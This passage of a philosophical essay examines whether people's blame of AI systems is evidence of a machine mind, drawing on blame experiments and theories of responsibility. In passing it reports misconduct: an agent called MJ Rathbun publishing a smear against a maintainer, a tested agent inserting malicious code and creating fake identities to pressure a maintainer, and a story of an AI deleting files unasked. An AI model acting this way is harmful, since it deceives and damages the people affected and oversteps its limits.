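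In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in a mock-jury experiment by taking the machine away. They gave 199 people in the United States two of four stories each. In one story, an AI system deletes a business's files, and the victim had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. In another, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. The researchers first taught participants basic tests of legal fault, such as whether someone had taken reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. Participants then divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself.

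Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear legal fault, and asked everyone to divide the points for fault again without the AI.

Three participants had each assigned 10 points of fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One now moved all 15 of the AI's points to the company, as someone would if they had meant the company when they blamed the AI. Another spread them over the victim, the company and the user, roughly in proportion to the points each already had. The third cut the company's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

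In 71 of the 97 cases in which someone had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of this was only because participants scaled up the other shares, like the participant who spread the points in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where scaling was possible, the victim or the user ended up with more than scaling would have given them. Few of these participants can have just meant the company when they blamed the AI. One did reason that way: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Another gave the AI 65 points for deleting the data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

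Some of the fault that participants assigned to the AI may still have been meant for the company. They faulted the AI in nearly 40% of cases where the company had helped to cause the harm, but in at most 16% of cases where it hadn't. But the AI's behavior also differed between these stories, which could explain some of the gap, since deleting someone's files looks worse than giving them an unsuitable diet plan.

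Requiring the points to add up to 100 also limits what the second round can show. Participants could not leave 15 points unassigned, so anyone who thought the AI alone was responsible for those points had to give them to someone they thought didn't deserve them. The victim's higher share may therefore reflect the form more than any change of mind about the victim. The result still matters for victims' compensation, because real juries have to fill in similar forms.

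Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" to mean legal fault, and their experiment was not designed to detect resentment. Participants who said a machine failed to take reasonable care could have been criticizing it morally or reporting a fault in it by a legal standard. The researchers also asked participants how much they thought the AI systems they used in daily life could plan, control themselves and feel. People who rated these abilities higher assigned only slightly more fault, if any, to the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, and neither was clearly different from zero.

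Experiments on humans and machines working together disagree about whether blame shifts both ways between them or mainly toward the human. In one of their three studies, Meier and colleagues found that the more people blamed either the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) instead reports that people shift responsibility onto the human member of a team, even when they are that human. People who take responsibility for a shared failure may see the AI as a tool they should have used better. They may also think of responsibility as a duty to put things right, which the AI can't do, in which case their answer is weak evidence of who they think did wrong.

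### What the number can hide

What a machine is called can change how much blame it gets. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) described 24 kinds of accident, such as a metal rod on a production line impaling a worker in the shoulder. They called the thing that caused the injury either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" and kept everything else the same. In two studies with about 145 participants each, the robots got more blame than the machines, by 0.29 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also thought the robots were more able to plan and control themselves, but not more able to feel. The manager in charge of safety got the same blame in both cases.

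The effect is small, but the physical accident was identical, so only the participants' idea of what caused it can have changed. Dawtry and Callan argue that people blame robots more because they see more agency in them. That fits the results, although the word "autonomous" might also have led participants to imagine a machine with more ways of going wrong.

A more basic problem is that the blame score combines causation with moral blame. It averages agreement with three statements: that the robot caused the accident, that it is morally responsible and that it is blameworthy. If someone fully agrees with the first statement and fully rejects the other two, their answers are 7, 1 and 1, and their score is 3. They blame the robot only as one might blame an asteroid, but they get the same score as someone who answers 3 to all three statements.

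Researchers average answers like these when they tend to rise and fall together, as they did here. Averaging is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it doesn't show that the three statements mean the same thing. Participants who see no point in calling a robot blameworthy in the full sense may read "blameworthy" as a question about what caused the accident. Reporting the three answers separately would be more informative, especially for the machines, where the causal answer probably accounts for most of the average score.

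An average can also hide differences between people. If half of a group gives a machine a blame score of 0 and the other half gives it 80, the average is 40, though nobody chose a score near 40. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants on harmful decisions by AI systems. How much people blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame. People who thought so blamed it as much as they blamed the humans involved, and the rest did not blame it.

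A similar split among participants may explain the middling scores in other experiments. Stuart and Kneer mention work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents and the rest weren't. In the mock-jury experiment, most participants gave the AI no fault at all. A gap between the average blame for a robot and for a human could therefore mean that everyone blames robots a little less, or that some people refuse on principle to blame them. In the second case, the gap would reflect people's views on what blame is for much more than their judgment of the robot's conduct.

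Lima and colleagues chose not to define "blame", because a definition would have steered participants towards the researchers' own idea of it. This is sensible in a study of how people use the word, but it means that two participants can give the same rating and mean different things by it. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the people who found machines suitable for blame had wrongdoing or malfunction in mind.

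### Anger and punishment

Lima and colleagues also use Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" for their participants' judgments of blame. But people can calmly give a robot a blame rating of 80 out of 100, which could count as blame on Hieronymi's account but not on Wallace's. To find out whether people resent machines, researchers have to measure feelings as well.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues measured outrage in research on discrimination. Their main result is the title of their paper, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. Outrage is closer than a blame rating to what Strawson had in mind, and the result makes sense if outrage responds to contempt and people see less contempt in an algorithm than in a prejudiced manager. The outrage people do feel about algorithmic discrimination may be directed at the company that used the algorithm, or at the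 fact that women or members of a minority had lost out again, rather than at the algorithm itself.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* found that when an AI system explained its decision in a plainly discriminatory way, for example by referring to someone's race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more but didn't blame the system more. A human official who gave such an explanation would reveal ugly attitudes, which people would normally resent. Participants seem to have thought the machine's explanation revealed something about the people responsible for it.

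There is some evidence on the other side. Stuart and Kneer describe an experiment by Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. This distinction has no obvious use in a fault report, since a washing machine that leaves clothes dirty is equally faulty either way. Holding back effort looks like not caring, which people resent in one another. But participants could also have reasoned that a robot able to do a task has less excuse for failing, as they might with an expensive car that breaks down.

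People's behavior can be more revealing than the ratings they give. Lima and colleagues mention that people attacked self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian. The attackers were evidently angry, and no researcher had prompted them with the word "blame". But damaging a car also costs its owner money, so they could have been targeting the company. The cars they damaged were also not the one that had killed the pedestrian, and people who resent a particular driver don't usually attack a different one.

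A wish to punish seems to go beyond both causal blame and a fault report. People don't punish frost for ruining a harvest, and they usually just replace a worn brake. In earlier research, Lima and other colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, but doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. The participants seem to have recognised that two of the main reasons for punishing people didn't apply to AI, so they weren't simply confused about machines.

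Part of the explanation may be that "punishing" an AI system could mean shutting it down or retraining it, which is how engineers deal with a faulty product. Researchers could check this by telling participants that the fault has already been fixed and asking whether they still want the system punished. Participants who no longer wanted punishment would have wanted a repair. The others might want a public statement that the victim had been wronged, which a punishment could provide even if the machine felt nothing. They might also be like the person who is furious with a program and feels foolish about it, in which case their wish to punish would be evidence of resentment but not of a belief that the machine deserved it.

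## Whether being blamed is evidence about a machine's inner nature

Someone who is furious with MJ Rathbun may take the fury itself as a clue. Nobody feels that way about a spreadsheet, so perhaps the agent has something that a spreadsheet lacks. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. People blame this system for what it did.
2. Things that people blame usually have a mind, a will or moral agency.
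3. Therefore, this system probably has at least one of these.

Similar reasoning works fairly well for people. If everyone in an office resents the same colleague, that colleague has probably been inconsiderate. The obvious objection is that people also blame asteroids, but how serious that objection is depends on what "blame" means in the argument.

If "blame" includes causal blame, the second step, that anything blamed has a mind, is false. Frost, bad wiring and asteroids are all to blame for things and have no minds. Fault reports about a machine aren't evidence of a mind either, since people also report faults in brakes.

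Suppose instead that "blame" means only personal blame. The second step is then much more plausible, and the asteroid is hardly a counterexample, because people very rarely resent asteroids. The homeowner who curses a piece of rock every morning resents one, but seems odd for that reason. Defenders of this version of the argument have to show that people blame machines personally and that such blame is reliable when its target is a machine. Experiments haven't settled how many people blame machines this way. Reliability is even harder to establish, because there is no agreed list of machines with minds to check the blame against.

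The argument is most tempting when "blame" changes meaning halfway through. Someone might cite the fairly high moral agency score that Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a self-driving Tesla as proof that people blame cars, and then add that people blame only beings with minds. But the added claim is plausible only for personal blame, which the score may not express.

Things with minds can also be causally to blame, so the asteroid comparison doesn't show that a machine lacks a mind either. The programmer caused the smear just as the asteroid caused the loss of the house. The comparison also leaves open whether blaming a machine is like blaming an asteroid. Someone may resent the agent exactly as they would resent the programmer, whether or not the agent deserves it.

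Blame is also better evidence of some properties than of others. People don't blame newborn babies, who do have minds, so a lack of blame is poor evidence that something lacks a mind. Personal blame bears most directly on whether its target has a will that can show disregard for others. If Semler is right that a being could be a moral agent without consciousness, then even if people blamed only moral agents, their blaming a machine would not show whether it feels anything.

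### How far blame should change the odds

Being blamed can be weak evidence that a machine has a will, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI systems, or 5%, have a will of the kind that matters to blame. Suppose also that people would blame 90% of the systems that have a will and 80% of those that don't. They would then blame 45 of the 50 and 760 of the other 950. If all we know about a system is that people blame it, the chance that it has a will is 45 in 805, or about 5.6%, only slightly above the original 5%.

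Now suppose people would blame 60% of the systems with a will but only 10% of those without. They would blame 30 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950, so 30 of the 125 blamed systems, or 24%, would have a will. These people overlook more of the systems with a will, but their blame is much better evidence because they are six times as likely to blame a system with a will as one without. Most of the systems they blame still have no will.

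The starting probability also matters. If the chance that an asteroid has a will is one in a million, blame of this better kind raises it only to about six in a million. So if we think a machine is more likely than an asteroid to have a will, we can dismiss the homeowner's resentment as evidence without dismissing everyone's resentment of machines.

Nobody knows the real figures, but some experiments suggest that people's blame doesn't distinguish well between machines that have a will and machines that don't. Blame varied with what the machine was called in Dawtry and Callan's studies, and with participants' general views about blaming machines in studies by Lima and colleagues. However, these participants only read short descriptions, which gave them little chance to detect a will, even if they would be good at it in real life.

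Blame would be better evidence of a machine's inner nature if it depended on what the system does across many situations. Researchers could test this by building two robots with the same body and voice, one that plays back a fixed script and one that pursues a goal and finds new ways around obstacles. If people blamed both equally for the same injury, their blame would be useless for telling the robots apart. Blame would also be better evidence if it came from people who knew how the system worked and would stop blaming it if they heard a good excuse. People who keep blaming a system no matter what they learn would presumably also blame one with no will.

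The number of people who blame a machine may add very little evidence about its inner nature. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. The tourist truthfully denies knowing where a secret briefcase is, but a spy would say the same. State television broadcasts the story, and over a billion people blame the tourist. Since they all rely on the same report, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one viewer's opinion. The same is true of a thousand people who blame MJ Rathbun after reading the same post.

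People blame a system because of what they think it did, so anyone who can examine its conduct directly learns little from their blame. Similarly, someone who sat through a whole trial learns much less from the jury's verdict than someone who missed it. Other people's blame is most useful when they have seen something we haven't. For example, staff who have worked with a system for a year may have noticed that it cuts corners only when nobody is checking, even if they can't list the occasions.

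### What produces blame without a mind

Designers can give a machine a human face or voice without giving it a will. Champagne observes that a missile with an angry face painted on it seems to "hunt" its target, and asks whether it is more reasonable to blame a machine with a jointed arm than to blame a cast-iron crane. The arm may make people angrier at the machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine has a will.

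Speech is a more serious source of error, because people who can give reasons can usually act on them too, while a robot can have one ability without the other. Champagne cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that did most to win people's trust weren't necessarily the parts that made it good at its task. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of grudges and excuses. A model could write the heading "Counterattack", which appears in MJ Rathbun's log, whether or not it had the grudge that readers naturally see in it.

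Journalists and companies can also imply that a machine has a will through the words they choose. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, complains that people now say AI models "escape" and "go rogue" when they act outside the limits their makers should have set. Ahmed thinks this language is convenient for technology companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public believes the models act autonomously. A rogue is someone who has thrown off obligations, so a reader who accepts the word has partly accepted that the model had obligations. If the reader then blames the model, the blame may be evidence only of the wording.

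The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, makes a similar objection, saying that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That seems to go too far the other way, at least for one agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The institute said the deception appeared "without specific prompting". Neither "going rogue" nor "following orders" describes that agent well, and either phrase would affect how much people blame it.

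According to a psychological theory called dyadic morality, people think of every moral act as involving an agent who helps or harms and a patient who is helped or harmed. If they see only one, they tend to infer the other, so someone who sees a victim may look for an agent to blame. An AI system is a convenient candidate when its operator is anonymous and its makers are far away.

Researchers have tested the theory mainly by looking at whether people attribute a mind to whatever is harmed. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), in *The Harm-Made Mind*, found that people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after learning that someone had intentionally harmed it. In one of the stories, a nurse deliberately unplugs the patient's food supply (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). Ward and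 colleagues call the effect a cognitive error, in which people assume that if there was moral harm, someone must have experienced it. When the victim was conscious to begin with, people attributed less mind to them after the harm. Helping a robot may also lead people to attribute more mind to it, as the title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* suggests.

Later tests suggest that harming a robot has only a small effect on how much mind people see in it. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the robot study twice, with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a Dr Richardson, who either oils the circuits of a robot called George or stabs its sensors with a scalpel. They mostly disagreed that George could feel pain, but disagreed slightly less if Richardson had stabbed it, by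 0.2 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The stabbing made no clear overall difference to how much mind they attributed to George. Reading that George could detect and show emotions had a much larger effect, raising its average score for mind by at least 1.2 points.

George was a victim, however, while an AI system that people blame is a culprit. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments with robots as culprits. In one, 129 participants watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an elderly man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. They attributed less mind to the attacker than to the helper, and this was equally true of the human and the robot.

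Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanize harmful robots as they do harmful people. Another of their experiments, which included a robot that did nothing, suggests a different explanation. On the capacity to feel, the attacking robot scored 2.7 out of 7, the inactive one 2.4 and the helpful one 3.4. The attacker may therefore have scored lower than the helper because kindness made the helper seem to have more of a mind, not because violence made the attacker seem to have less.

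On either explanation, the result is a problem for the view that people blame machines because they have noticed a mind in them. Participants considered the attacks very wrong, yet they saw less mind in the attackers than in the helpers. The experiments don't refute the argument, because judging an act wrong is not the same as blaming whoever did it. But they cast doubt on whether seeing a mind in a machine and condemning it are as closely linked as the argument requires.

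### Whether blame can make something blameworthy

In the argument from blame, blame detects something that is already there, as a smoke alarm detects smoke. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, rejects this picture and compares being blameworthy to being funny. Monty Python's Ministry of Silly Walks, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* and a ketchup bottle that makes a farting noise are all funny, but they seem to have little else in common. Incongruity doesn't explain why they are funny, because a Dalí painting can be incongruous and merely baffle people. Shoemaker argues that they all merit amusement, and that being funny is the same thing as meriting amusement.

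Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, set out the claim that someone is blameworthy for an action if and only if they merit anger for it, and that they are blameworthy because they merit that anger. Philosophers call this response-dependence because it explains blameworthiness through people's responses.

On Shoemaker's theory, anger at a machine, however great, does not by itself make the machine blameworthy. It could on a cruder theory, which holds that the blameworthy is whatever typically makes people angry in standard conditions. Shoemaker rejects that theory partly because typical responses can be wrong, as when a crowd laughs at a comedian who isn't funny. Another problem is that the cruder theory would make an asteroid blameworthy if human nature were such that falling rocks typically enraged people.

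Shoemaker can say that an asteroid doesn't merit anger, no matter how many people are angry with it. But then people can also be angry with a machine that doesn't merit anger, so their anger is still at most evidence that the machine is blameworthy. Shoemaker's theory changes what they would be right or wrong about, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

Heyndels and De Mesel doubt that Shoemaker's theory is stable. If anger is fitting whenever something triggers people's sense of anger, he has returned to the cruder theory. If anger is fitting only when that sense is working properly, then blameworthiness seems to depend on the standard of proper working rather than on people's responses. They suggest that Shoemaker could avoid this problem by saying that being blameworthy and meriting anger depend on each other.

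The asteroid illustrates their objection. It is natural to say that anger doesn't fit an asteroid because an asteroid has no will, which is a fact about asteroids and not about anger. Shoemaker could accept this, because the theory allows that facts about the target make anger fitting in each case. Anger would explain only why having a will matters to blame at all.

Brink and Nelkin, whom Shoemaker quotes as opponents, say that reactive attitudes are evidence of when to hold people responsible but don't make them responsible. This view is the most favorable to the argument from blame. But their claim is about people, and attitudes that are good evidence about people may be useless as evidence about machines. The attitudes can also mislead about people. Shoemaker reports John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's objection that a society that didn't hold women or minorities responsible would be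 mistaken about them.

### Whether society decides

*Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (Torrance, 2013) describes a more radical view, social relationism, and finds versions of it in the work of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Relationists deny that there is an objective answer to whether a robot is conscious or has moral status. They hold that the answer depends on the attitudes and practices a society develops.

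Torrance's example is a gardening robot that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it for poor mowing. Torrance, a realist, thinks there is a fact about whether the robot is suffering. A whole society could be wrong about it, by pitying a robot that feels nothing or by ignoring one that is in pain. Relationists think that once society has settled on how to regard the robot, there is no further fact to be wrong about.

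Torrance is mainly concerned with whether machines can be moral patients, but someone could extend relationism to blame. Widespread blame of AI agents would then be part of what made them responsible, rather than evidence of some independent fact. But if a machine's status doesn't depend on its inner properties, we can't infer those properties from its status.

The asteroid is a problem for relationism if a society's practice of blaming something is enough to make it responsible. A relationist could accept that the statue of Theagenes really was a defendant on Thasos, since courts decide who is a defendant, but it is much harder to accept that the statue was to blame in the way a human murderer would have been. The relationist might answer that responsibility requires a richer relationship than a trial, and that nobody can work or argue with a statue or an asteroid. That answer rules out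 rocks and may include chatbots, but it relies on what the thing can do, which looks like a step towards realism.

Champagne uses the example of the tourist against views of this kind. However many people blame the tourist, the tourist still won't know where the briefcase is, so holding someone responsible doesn't make them responsible. This is convincing about what the tourist knows and did. Champagne also discusses a woman in Quebec who had worked as a nurse for 20 years when health officials found that she was an impostor, and takes the alarm to show that people care whether someone is a real nurse. This example is less helpful to realists, because a real nurse has a licence, which a society grants.

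Torrance also imagines robots holding a convention for the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth, where they debate whether human beings are conscious. Some say there is no fact of the matter. A human listener would find this absurd, because people feel pain whatever the robots decide. The example is more persuasive about consciousness than about responsibility, which partly concerns what members of a society may demand of one another, so a society could plausibly have some say in it.

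### Judging by behaviour

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, allows that moral status may depend on hidden facts such as consciousness, but argues that we can know about these only through behaviour. Danaher concludes that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being we agree has moral status, we should grant the robot the same status. In one of his examples, a man learns that his wife of twenty years is from the Andromeda galaxy and made of silicon. It would be cruel of him to stop treating her as someone who matters when she behaves just as she always has.

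Danaher's theory uses a robot's behaviour to judge what we owe it, and a baby could pass such a test without being responsible for anything. To pass a similar test for blame, a machine would have to behave like a being that can do wrong and answer for it. For example, it might act on an apology even in new situations where ignoring it would be convenient. MJ Rathbun left its article up after apologising, which counts against it, although some people also fail to act on their apologies.

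Danaher's theory doesn't grant the asteroid moral status, because the asteroid doesn't behave like anything that has it. Public attitudes don't count in themselves on this theory either. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face, but for Danaher Sophia's behavior is what matters. Blame from people is at most a reason to look more closely at what a machine does.

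A robot's makers might have designed it merely to put on a good show. Danaher compares this worry to suspecting that a friend with a limp is faking. If the friend is jumping up and down the next day, the suspicion was right, but if the limp is consistent, we have no grounds for it. Danaher also counts brain activity as behaviour, so what researchers observe inside an AI model should presumably count too, and it could expose a performance that looks convincing from outside.

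Michael Hauskeller objects that if we can explain a robot's behaviour by its programming, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything more. Danaher replies that evolution and selective breeding are design processes too, and nobody thinks they deprive people or animals of moral status. This is a good answer to the general worry about design, but it is less effective for machines that learned to imitate people. A language model can write a convincing complaint because it has learned from so many human ones, whereas dogs didn't learn to yelp by studying records of other animals in pain. The model's complaints are therefore weaker evidence of pain than a dog's yelp, and its apologies are weaker evidence of remorse than a person's.

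### What public blame is a signal of

Blame of AI may be better evidence about the people and institutions around a system than about the system itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, propose treating public blame of AI as a "diagnostic signal". They think AI systems can't be responsible for anything, because such systems lack intention and moral understanding. But they also think that dismissing all blame of AI as scapegoating wastes information about what went wrong.

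In one of Killoran and Park's examples, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that a program called nH Predict led the company to refuse care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using the program despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. A patient's relative who says "the algorithm did it" may be wrong about who is responsible but still right that something failed. Killoran and Park sort such complaints by the failure each suggests.

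| Type of blame | What people say | What it may be a signal of |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The makers or users of the system have not explained it well enough |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | An institution has given the system authority that people should have kept |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The system's design, training or use has allowed a serious breach of moral or safety standards |

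Blame is more promising as evidence about who has control than as evidence of a mind. People are probably much more likely to complain of having no control when a system overrules them than when they can overrule it, but we have no similar reason to think they can detect a will in it. Complaints about control are also easier to check, since an investigator can find out whether staff could reverse the program's decisions.

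Killoran and Park draw their categories from earlier research, but they don't measure how often each type of blame accompanies the failure they link to it. Some people who say they don't know how a system works haven't read a good explanation that is available. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a system is working well. The families' lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing, so an institution that waited for complaints might have noticed little.

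In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh objected that in practice nobody could find out who had deployed the agent. This is a complaint about diminished control. The platforms that host such agents' accounts could try to fix the problem, and they would have the same reason to do so whether or not the agent had a mind.
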